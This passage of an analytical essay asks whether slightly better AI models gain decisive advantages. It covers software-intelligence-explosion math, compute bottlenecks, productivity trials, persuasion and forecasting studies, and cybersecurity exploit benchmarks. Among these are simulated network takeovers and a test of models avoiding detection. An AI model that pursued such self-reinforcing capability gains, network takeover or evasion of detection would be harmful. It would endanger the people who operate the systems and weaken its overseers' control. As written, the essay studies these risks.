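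Shared access can also produce a tie, because a capable model on sale to everyone gives its users no advantage over one another. In July 2026, a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers at the University of California each proved the same cryptography result. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that they had used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways.

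The cost of a discovery can't have kept many competitors out either. Anthropic's model generated 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to find the algorithm. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), OpenAI reported using about 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens over 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. At a hypothetical price of $50 per million tokens, the first run would cost $700 and the second $6.5 million. The $700 estimate is too low, though, if the token count leaves out failed attempts at this and other problems.

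### How better AI could speed up AI research

Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not improve either company's next model, but a discovery about how to train or run AI models could, and the improved model might then make further discoveries sooner. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this possibility for the research organisation Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

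Their argument is about software efficiency, which is how much useful AI work a laboratory gets from a fixed set of chips. Suppose that AI can do all the research a laboratory needs. Doubling software efficiency then lets the laboratory do twice as much research per day on the same chips. But ideas also get harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Which effect wins depends on the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles:

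$$\text{efficiency} = (\text{total effort so far})^{\,r}$$

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2 to the power of 1/r times as much research as the one before, while research goes twice as fast. The time needed therefore changes at each doubling by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress keeps a steady pace. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Below 1, each takes longer. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the later ones would go like this:

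| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 283 days | 6,400 days |
| 0.8 | 119 days | 200 days |
| 1.0 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 1.2 | 89 days | 63 days |
| 3.6 | 61 days | 14 days |

Eth and Davidson argued from the history of software progress that r could well be above 1. In a later Forethought paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. The table shows that AI research would almost stop after a few doublings at the bottom of that range and accelerate sharply within months at the top.

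The range is wide because r is hard to measure. Researchers estimate it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast total research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled every 12 months and total effort doubled every 14, r would be about 1.2. But if a better count showed that total effort had doubled every 10 months, r would be about 0.8, and the forecast would change from acceleration to slowdown. Nobody knows exactly how much AI research is done worldwide, and much of it happens inside companies that don't publish it.

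Even with r at 1.2, each doubling would take 78% more research than the last, and it would arrive sooner only because research would be faster. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes a strict test for recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems keep building better successors. Each system must help produce one that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. If work means computation, an r of 1.2 would pass, because each doubling would need about 11% less computation than the one before.

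Sunehag stresses that AI progress can speed up even if AI improvement has not begun to feed on itself. More people can join the field, companies can buy more chips, and researchers can share more code and methods. Economists have found many industries in which research effort rose while each unit of effort produced less. Rapid progress alone is therefore not evidence of such a feedback loop.

### What feedback would do to a lead

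When r is above 1, a leading laboratory's capability advantage can grow even if its head start stays the same length. Suppose two laboratories have the same chips, the same starting software and an r of 1.2, but one automates its research 100 days before the other. Both follow the same path, so the second is always 100 days behind. When the leader finishes its first doubling, it is one doubling ahead. By its tenth, it is about two and a half doublings ahead and gets almost six times as much AI work from the same chips as the second.

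If r were 0.8 instead, the gap would shrink. By the leader's tenth doubling, its 100-day lead would equal only about a fifth of a doubling, and the two laboratories would be nearly equal.

A modest but lasting advantage in chips could outweigh a small head start in models. If the second laboratory had 25% more chips and could do 25% more research with them, it would catch up 500 days after the leader began, before the leader's seventh doubling. From then on, the feedback would work in the second laboratory's favour.

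Feedback strengthens a lead only if most of the benefit stays inside the laboratory that produced it, so the two laboratories would also have to keep their discoveries secret. If the leader published its methods or they leaked, the follower could skip part of the search.

### Experiments need chips

The strongest argument against rapid feedback is that AI researchers can't work out everything by thinking. They have to train models to see which ideas work, and this takes scarce, expensive chips. Even a thousand AI researchers with good ideas may have to wait to test them on the same machines.

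A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that research output depends on both thinking and experiments, with a weight of a for thinking:

$$\text{research output} = \text{thinking}^{\,a} \times \text{experiments}^{\,1-a}$$

If better software increases the amount of thinking but not the number of experiments, progress accelerates only if r multiplied by a, the weight on thinking, is more than 1. With r at 1.2, the weight would have to be above 83%. At a weight of 70%, the product is 0.84, and progress slows down even though r is above 1. With r at 3.6, a weight of 28% would be enough.

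Better software can also reduce the computing that experiments need. If researchers can train a model of a given ability with half as much computing, they can run twice as many tests on models of that ability. The shortage of computing therefore limits research most when an idea has to work at the scale of the largest models, since those tend to grow as fast as a laboratory can afford. It matters much less if small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones.

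In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. More researchers could make up for a lack of chips in one version of their analysis, but not in the version that accounted for the growing size of the leading models. Neither result is secure, because the data cover only four companies over a period when people did nearly all the research.

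### The ceiling from work that AI can't do

Chips are one example of a more general limit. If AI speeds up part of a job and the rest goes on at the old pace, the rest soon takes up most of the time. Let A be the share of the work that a laboratory automates, measured by the time it used to take, and let S be how many times faster AI does that share. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

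$$\frac{1}{(1-A) + A/S}$$

If S is unlimited, the second term in the denominator disappears and the factor is 1 divided by the share of the work that AI doesn't do. Automating 90% of the work leaves a tenth of it, so research can go at most 10 times as fast. Automating 95% leaves a twentieth, which raises the limit to 20 times.

| Share automated | AI is 10 times as fast | AI has unlimited speed |
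|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times the pace | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

A small margin between two models could matter a great deal in research. A laboratory whose model can take over 95% of the work has twice the maximum speedup of one whose model can take over 90%, but it gets the full benefit only if its model is extremely fast. If both models do their share 10 times as fast as people, research goes 6.9 times as fast with the better model and 5.3 times as fast with the other, a difference of about 30%.

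The work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis roughly illustrates the problem. If the model's search took one day and the rewriting ten, an infinitely fast model would have cut the total from eleven days to ten. The human examination will take longer still. According to Novaknown, as of late November the three organisers had set no date for a report, and a conference may follow in 2027. A laboratory that only wants to use a discovery can skip some of this, but it still has to check that the discovery works.

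A laboratory can raise the ceiling on how much AI speeds up its research by reorganising the work around what AI does well. It might replace one large experiment that people have to supervise with hundreds of small ones that AI can run alone. Better models will also take over some of the work that people still do. Even if the ceiling were 10 times the old pace, a laboratory that reached it would make ten years' worth of progress in a year, while a rival at 5 times the old pace would make five.

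### How much faster does AI make people work?

Most of the careful measurements cover ordinary programming, which is only a part of AI research. The best-known trials date from before 2026 and are now out of date. In a 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to build a small web server. Those with the assistant finished about 56% faster. The task was short and self-contained, so nobody had to understand a large existing program.

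METR's trial in early 2025 used more realistic work and had the opposite result. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, collected 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. With AI, the developers took 19% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

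That error is a reason to be careful with surveys. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) reported that the company's engineers and researchers thought AI made them about 50% more productive. If they misjudged their speed as badly as METR's developers did, the true gain would be about zero. The error may well have been smaller, since the two groups used different tools on different work, but employees of an AI company are unlikely to be neutral judges of its product.

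METR repeated its trial with newer tools from August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain. They were probably too low, because developers had to do half of their tasks without AI and many held back tasks that they didn't want to do that way, which kept the largest gains out of the results.

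An 18% saving in time makes programming about 1.2 times as fast. If programming takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, research would be only about 1.08 times as fast. Even if AI made programming ten times as fast, research would be less than 1.6 times as fast. To speed up research further, a laboratory needs AI that can also choose experiments, interpret the results and notice when something has gone wrong.

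METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven engineering tasks from AI research. When each had two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours each, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agents. The agents made quick progress and then ran out of useful ideas, while the experts kept improving. Those agents are now two years old, and newer ones can complete much longer tasks, but the result still shows why a short test can be a poor guide to performance on a long research project.

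None of these trials included Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra or anything as capable. More recent figures mostly measure activity. Sunehag cites GitHub's count of 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. That doesn't mean progress grew fivefold, because agents may split their work into smaller pieces or write code that nobody needs. People still decide which changes to keep, and they don't have five times as much time to review them.

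An improvement may also take less human effort than before but more computation in total, as Sunehag points out. This speeds up research if people are the scarce resource. But if chips are scarce, as the case against rapid feedback assumes, handing more work to machines could slow research down, because agents would compete with experiments for them.

### Is any laboratory pulling away?

If AI had already made AI research much faster, the best models should be improving faster than before. Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Five months of research at twice the usual pace would produce a jump of about that size. An unusually large training run, a good idea or luck could also explain it, and one model isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. Several consecutive models above the old trend would be better evidence, especially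 if spending on chips had not also grown faster than before.

If a lead were self-reinforcing, the gap between the best laboratory and the next would also grow. In the autumn of 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stayed clearly ahead on the index for long. The two companies' refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also came close together, and both used internal models that the public index doesn't include.

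Both companies may still be speeding up, since two laboratories with similar models and similar chips would accelerate at a similar rate. The feedback could then move both further ahead of laboratories with fewer chips or less capable models without giving either an advantage over the other. Public data can't rule this out. The companies publish the scores of the models they release, but an outsider would need to know how much research their internal models do, how many chips they use and how much sooner the next improvement arrives as a result.

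## In which domains does a small margin buy little?

In persuasion, forecasting, weather prediction and everyday business, a slightly better model usually gets slightly better results. AI has made real progress in these domains, but each lacks some of the conditions that make a small margin valuable in exploit development.

### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion by chatbots, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their answers with those of a control group.

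The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, and each tenfold increase in training compute added only about 1.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1), with no sign of a threshold. If a typical conversation moves somebody from 50 to 59.4, a model with ten times the compute would move them to about 61, and one with a hundred times the compute would move them to between 62 and 63.

Cheaper changes had larger effects. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different later training were 3.5 points apart. A small open-weight model matched one of those versions when a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn.

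Even a large difference in human skill has a modest effect on persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that random members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, largely because it could write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it tied with the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. Rival AI models can all write quickly, so speed gives none of them much of an advantage.

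The gap between AI and people was wider when money was at stake. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and one with a professional canvasser by about 7p. This shows that AI can be much more persuasive than experts, but not that one strong model is much more persuasive than another.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models directly in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support for a policy by 18.7 percentage points in the direction it argued for, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The order was the same for both policies in that experiment, so at least the gap between first and last is probably real. But the prompt could matter more than the model. GPT-5's effect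 was 20.4 points with a plain instruction to persuade and 11.0 with an instruction to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

General capability seems a poor guide to small differences in persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues conclude that general gains in capability have made models substantially more persuasive. The newer models clearly beat campaign adverts, which an older model had only matched. That conclusion may be right over several generations of models, but Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four, even though it had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 on a hard general exam. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant effect from the choice of model alone, although seven studies could easily be too few to detect one.

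Errors have little room to compound in a conversation of a few turns, and one weak argument doesn't ruin it. Opinions also change by degrees. An election, however, has a fixed threshold, because the side with more votes wins. Suppose two campaigns each get 50,000 voters to talk to a chatbot, one using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other GPT-5. If every change of opinion became a vote, the campaign with the more persuasive model would gain about 1,550 more votes than the other.

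Most of that lead would probably fade before polling day. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the same share survived in the election example, the lead would shrink to roughly 230 votes. That could decide an extremely close election, but the other campaign could make up for its weaker model by reaching 60,000 voters instead of 50,000. Reaching voters may be the harder problem for both campaigns, since few people will sit through a long political conversation with a chatbot without being paid.

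### Forecasting

AI forecasters went from far behind professionals to nearly level with them in about a year. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, AI systems that forecast on their own. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer.

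For a yes-or-no question, the score depends on the probability that each team gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{lead} = 100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{first team's probability}}{\text{second team's probability}}\right)$$

A 20-point lead is like giving a 60% chance to an event that then happens, while the other team gives it 49%. With a 0.26-point lead, the other team's forecast would be about 59.8%.

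Chance limits how far any forecaster can get ahead. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a perfect forecaster says so. A rival who says 50% will trail by 8.2 points on average, but one who says 65% will trail by only 0.6. Correcting large errors therefore raises a forecaster's score much more than correcting small ones. This may partly explain why the bots caught up so quickly and why the change since spring has been so small. Nobody knows how close the professionals are to the best possible forecasts, so a much better forecaster might still beat them clearly.

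Luck also makes a small lead hard to see. In the same example, if the event happens, the perfect forecaster gains 7.4 points on the rival who says 65%, but loses 15.4 points to that rival if it doesn't. Metaculus's spring 2026 analysis gives a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' average score over 99 questions. With that much variation, reducing the margin of error to 0.26 points would take about 19,000 questions.

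The choice of model made little visible difference among Metaculus's own forecasting bots in the spring. Metaculus gave 65 of them the same prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 points against the others, while the much older o3 averaged 8.5. The software around a model may matter more, since none of these bots reached the top ten in the open tournament, where outside developers could build more elaborate systems.

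In forecasting, adding more bots does not make up for the lack of better ones. In the summer, the combined forecast of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. An attacker can try an exploit hundreds of times and keep the attempt that works, but a forecaster can't pick out the best forecast this way because nobody can check it before the event.

Copying can be an easy alternative to skill, however. On the ForecastBench test, the best AI systems have probably drawn level with superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. For some questions, forecasters can see the current price on a prediction market. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and that none demonstrably did better, so someone with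 no skill could match nearly all of them by copying it.

A small edge can still win a ranked contest. On August 20, 2026, a bot led the best human in the Summer Metaculus Cup by about 6% (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). A small edge can also add up over many bets. Someone with a 51% chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 independent bets, before fees. But the edge has to be over the market price, and the ForecastBench results don't show such an edge.

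### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasts have improved gradually for decades. Errors in the predicted track have fallen by more than half since the 1990s (ClickOrlando, *Inside the new technology transforming hurricane forecasts this hurricane season*, 2026). Google DeepMind's AI model makes three-day forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day ones (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). In 2025, its track forecasts for 12 to 72 hours ahead were slightly better than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones (The Weather Network, *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes*).

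Weather forecasting does involve a long chain, because each day's forecast builds on the previous day's and the errors grow. But a longer chain makes the forecast blurrier, whereas one fatal mistake can end a software attack. Suppose that a forecast starts with an error of e, that the error doubles every two days, and that forecasters can accept an error of up to E. The forecast then stays useful for

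$$2 \times \log_2\left(\frac{E}{e}\right) \text{ days}$$

Halving the starting error of a weather forecast makes it useful for two more days, however long it was useful before. In the earlier formula for tasks with many steps, halving the error rate doubled the length of the task. Once forecasts already reach several days ahead, the same improvement therefore extends them by a much smaller proportion.

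Gradual improvement can still change a yes-or-no decision such as whether to evacuate. Suppose officials won't order an evacuation until the forecast is as accurate as two-day forecasts used to be. They once had to wait until 48 hours before the storm, but can now act 72 hours before. A city that needs 60 hours to evacuate now has enough time. A town that needs 24 hours already had enough, and a region that needs 96 hours still doesn't.

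Even when a slightly better forecast changes the decision, the average benefit may be small. If an evacuation costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion of harm when the storm hits, officials should order it whenever the chance of a hit is above 10%. Raising the estimate from 9% to 11% changes the right decision, but the expected benefit of evacuating is only $10 million after costs, because 11% is barely above the threshold.

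Correcting a large error is worth far more than a small margin. Before Hurricane Isaias reached Florida in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that it would head for southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Officials relying on the conventional forecast could have prepared the wrong state. But this was one storm, and eNCA quotes the center's operations chief as saying individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. The center's specialists therefore decide which models to trust and blend them.

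The better model gives its owner no decisive advantage here. The center publishes its forecasts for everyone, and a storm can't respond to them.

### Business

A company can have a very good model and still make no more money. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Of those who used AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive. But only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

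At the recent pace, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have risen by about 12 points between the two surveys, more than twice Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra. If that much progress didn't change the share of companies with higher profits, switching to a model five points better probably wouldn't either.

The 37% figure can miss some progress, because a company where AI's contribution grew from 1% of profit to 4% would count the same in both years. But the share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of profit and described its value as significant also stayed at about 6%. The figures are respondents' own estimates, and many companies may not have been using the best models.

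Among that successful 6%, nearly three quarters said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that the main limit is increasingly how much change an organisation can absorb. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* reports that the consulting firm Accenture also found that companies change their processes more slowly than they adopt AI. McKinsey and Accenture both sell advice on reorganising companies, so they have an interest in this explanation. Successful companies may also find it easier to pay for a reorganisation. The explanation is still plausible, because if AI halves the time it takes to write a sales proposal but the customer still takes six weeks to decide, the sale happens hardly any sooner.

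Software purchases may be an exception. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding agents. A slightly better agent could change such a decision by making a project feasible. Once several agents can do the project, the company can choose the cheapest.

### How the domains compare

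A gap of a few months on general tests can be much larger in mathematics. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems. The best system solved nine, and the only one built on an open-weight model solved none. Open-weight models had trailed by only about four months on general benchmarks in May. Reviewers judged the open-weight system generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025, which puts it at least ten months behind in mathematics.

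The table gives a rough judgement of how far each domain meets the conditions for a strong effect and which factors outside the model limit the result.

| Domain | Chain of steps | Checking a result | Fixed bar | Reward for being first | Outside bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | Long | Quick | High | Large if defenders haven't fixed the flaw | Defences and security teams |
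| Finding software flaws | Many separate searches | Usually quick | Lower | Some | People to fix the flaws |
| Protein design | Short for a binder, long for a medicine | Weeks in a laboratory | Yes | Patents | Laboratory work and clinical trials |
| Mathematics | Long | Quick for formal proofs | High | Mostly credit | Human review |
| AI research | Long | Slow for large experiments | Varies | Possibly large if secret | Chips |
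| Persuasion | Short | Surveys or votes | Only in a vote | Usually small | Attention and reach |
| Forecasting | Short | Only after the event | No | Contests and markets | Chance |
| Hurricane forecasts | Long, but errors only blur the result | Within days | Only for decisions such as evacuation | None | Time to evacuate |
| Business | Varies | Often needs a person | Varies | Usually small | Organisation and cost |

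## Are the jumps real, and can tests miss them?

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps in AI ability years before any model could break into a company's network. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. In one of their examples, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of short sums, but a version with 13 billion parameters scored much higher. That rise could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

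Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring could create such a jump, a possibility Wei and colleagues had also mentioned. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

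Suppose six models each write out a ten-digit answer, and the chance of getting each digit right rises in equal steps from one model to the next.

| Model | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 11% |
| E | 90% | 35% |
| F | 100% | 100% |

With partial credit, each model scores ten points higher than the last. If only fully correct answers count, the first three score close to zero, and the last model scores 65 points higher than the one before it. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. On a 100-question test, model A would have a 91% chance of getting none right and model B a 55% chance, so a tester could easily record zero for both.

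When only full success matters, a score that counts only full successes describes what people can do with a model, even if smooth improvement produced its sudden jump. A payment to an account number with nine correct digits out of ten doesn't reach the right person. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Opus 4.6 got halfway on average and Mythos Preview a little over two thirds of the way, but only Mythos Preview ever took over the network. Partial credit is still informative in that test, since an intruder who gets halfway may already have stolen something. It is also more useful for prediction, because it keeps changing while the full-success score is stuck at zero.

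### Predicting a jump

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a particular task and found that the jump in performance then happened in less capable models. By varying the amount of extra training, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. This is useful, but a fourfold increase in compute is a fairly short range for a forecast.

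Luck can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, each run either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, and the share of successful runs changed gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump when the odds of success had improved only a little. Developers can't afford to train their largest models dozens of times, so they may not know whether a jump would happen again.

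Fogelson and colleagues extend Schaeffer's argument into a formula that links full success to training compute:

$$\text{accuracy} = e^{-LT}, \qquad L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here L is the model's average loss per token, which is close to its error rate when errors are rare. T is the number of tokens that all have to be right, C is effective training compute, and A and α are constants. LT is roughly the expected number of mistakes in one answer. With 3.5 expected mistakes, the model succeeds 3% of the time, and with 0.69 it succeeds half the time.

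On a graph with compute on a logarithmic scale, this gives a fairly abrupt S-shaped curve, but each step along that scale is a huge increase in compute. Going from 3% to 50% takes a fivefold cut in the error rate. If halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute, that rise takes about 37,000 times the compute.

No developer increases compute by nearly that much from one model to the next. Compounding errors can explain why success rises faster than partial credit, but under this formula they can't explain why GPT-6 Astra always passed a test that GPT-5.6 Sol never passed. The formula leaves out a model's ability to notice and fix its mistakes, which may have improved a great deal in newer models.

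A general index can predict some results very well. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician's blog post, fits METR's time horizons to Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizon. The fitted line predicts a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview and 19 hours for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later. METR couldn't check the first prediction properly, because its longest task took 30 hours and very few took more than 16, but the predicted 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, 5.5 hours, was short enough to measure.

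### Was the general margin small?

Only cases where the general margin was small can show that a small margin can become a decisive advantage. Two of the largest jumps in the cybersecurity results were from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and from Sol to Astra, but the general margin between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was not small.

Anthropic (2026) describes "a striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks in its system card for Mythos Preview, the report on its tests of the model. Epoch AI's public data from September give Opus 4.6 a score of 155 but don't include Mythos Preview, so the best available figures come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line of Anthropic's earlier models, which rose by 13.6 points a year. If Opus 4.6 was on that line, the two months between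 the releases add another 2.3 points, making the general gap about eight points, or seven months of ordinary progress. That is well above Fable 5.2's five-point lead in November.

Sol and Astra are a better test, although the size of the gap depends on who measured it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index of 166 for Astra and 162 for Sol. Epoch AI later raised Astra's score to 169, but it also raised Claude Fable 5.1's from 164 to 166, so much of Astra's increase probably came from a change in the scale. OpenAI's announcement of Astra gives the two models almost identical scores on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another average of many benchmarks. But in an article on September 9, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 53, six points more than Sol. The scores in that article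 are lower for every model, presumably because the firm had moved to a version of the index with harder tests.

| General index | Sol | Astra | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, September | 162 | 166 | 4 |
| Artificial Analysis, version 4.1.1 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 0.3 |
| Artificial Analysis, September 9 | 47 | 53 | 6 |

The two organisations' points aren't the same size, so only the two Artificial Analysis rows can be compared directly, and they differ the most. This is probably because Astra improved so unevenly, which makes an average of its results depend heavily on which tests are included. In OpenAI's tests, its score on a set of hard science questions rose from 94.6% to 96.0%, with little room left to improve, while its score on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of practical scientific computing tasks, rose from 22.4% to 64.6%. Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about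 45 Elo points below Sol on one test of office work.

The same unevenness shows up between whole domains. Lee gives Astra 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks and 164 on an index of software engineering benchmarks, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If the two scales are comparable, the six-point difference between Astra's scores is larger than the overall difference between Astra and Sol.

### How much of the jump does the general margin explain?

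Epoch AI's steeper example, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, has a slope of 0.21. As a rough estimate from the ECI formula, a four-point gain on a benchmark that steep multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.3, and an eight-point gain by about 5.4. The next table applies this to published results from Irregular, OpenAI and ExploitGym. The testers used different conditions, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

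| Test | General gap | Older model | Expected for the newer model | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 8 points | 1.7% | 8% | 17% |
| ExploitGym, Sol and Astra | 4 points | 30% | 50% | 42% |
| FrontierCyber, Sol and Astra | 4 points | 15% | 29% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench, Sol and Astra | 4 points | 27% | 46% | 59% |
| ExploitBench on flaws from June to August, Sol and Astra | 4 points | 5.5% | 12% | 39% |

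Most of the newer models' results are better than a steep benchmark would predict, but for some the difference is small enough that measurement error could explain it. If the true gap between Sol and Astra was six points, which is possible because each score is uncertain by about three points, the formula would predict 38% on FrontierCyber and 57% on CyScenarioBench. Irregular measured 38% and 59%. On ExploitGym, Astra scored below the prediction.

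On the recent ExploitBench flaws, however, a six-point gap would put Astra at only 17%, less than half its actual score. The difference is even more extreme on AISI's "Zero Energy" range, where Sol never succeeded and Astra succeeded in all 11 completed attempts. Either success rises far more steeply with general capability on these tests than on ARC-AGI, or Astra had improved much more at exploitation than in general. Two models aren't enough to tell which, so testers would need results from several models with known general scores, preferably including some between Sol and Astra.

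There is also a selection effect, because people notice tests on which a new model jumped from near zero and rarely notice those on which it gained two points. Irregular found almost no difference between Sol and Astra at avoiding detection, but that result got much less publicity than the 100% score on ExploitBench. On this evidence, the jumps in cybersecurity are real, but "slightly better model" describes Astra only moderately well and Mythos Preview hardly at all.

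### Mythos Preview on a cybersecurity index

Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index avoids some of these problems because it measures the margin in that domain. In June 2026 it put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5).

Mythos Preview's seemingly modest seven-month lead in cybersecurity is close to its general lead, since 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend amounts to about five months. The two trends cover different sets of models, but there is little sign that Mythos Preview was much further ahead in cybersecurity than elsewhere. Yet it regularly built full exploits, which its rivals almost never managed, so seven months of progress can apparently be enough to make that difference.

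Early tests hid the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because the benchmarks were saturated and the version of Mythos Preview tested was unfinished. Sceptics had pointed out that the two models did about equally well in those tests and that GPT-5.5's release had not caused a catastrophe. A benchmark can be saturated well below 100% if some of its questions are faulty. In CyberGym, a set of 1,507 old flaws, about 5% of the descriptions were too vague for a model to know which flaw to trigger. Epoch AI therefore treated 95% as the maximum score, but suspected that the true maximum was lower and that models had effectively reached it already.

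Suppose two models score 93% and 90% on such a benchmark, where the highest possible score is 95%. The first has failed 2.1% of the usable questions and the second 5.3%, so the second fails two and a half times as often, although their scores are only three points apart. That would be a large difference in an attack with many steps.

OpenAI's tests of Sol and Astra show that a test can also miss a large gap by being too easy for the stronger model. On the original ExploitBench flaws, Sol scored 78.5% and Astra 100%, so Astra's score was less than a third higher. On the flaws from June to August, Astra's score was seven times as high as Sol's. Because Astra reached the maximum on the original flaws, that result can't show how far its ability exceeded what the test measured.

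The unfinished version of Mythos Preview was a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during development. Epoch AI notes that people who reported a tie may have been right, because they were describing a different model. AISI also got better results from a newer checkpoint, and warns that notable jumps in capability can happen without a new release.

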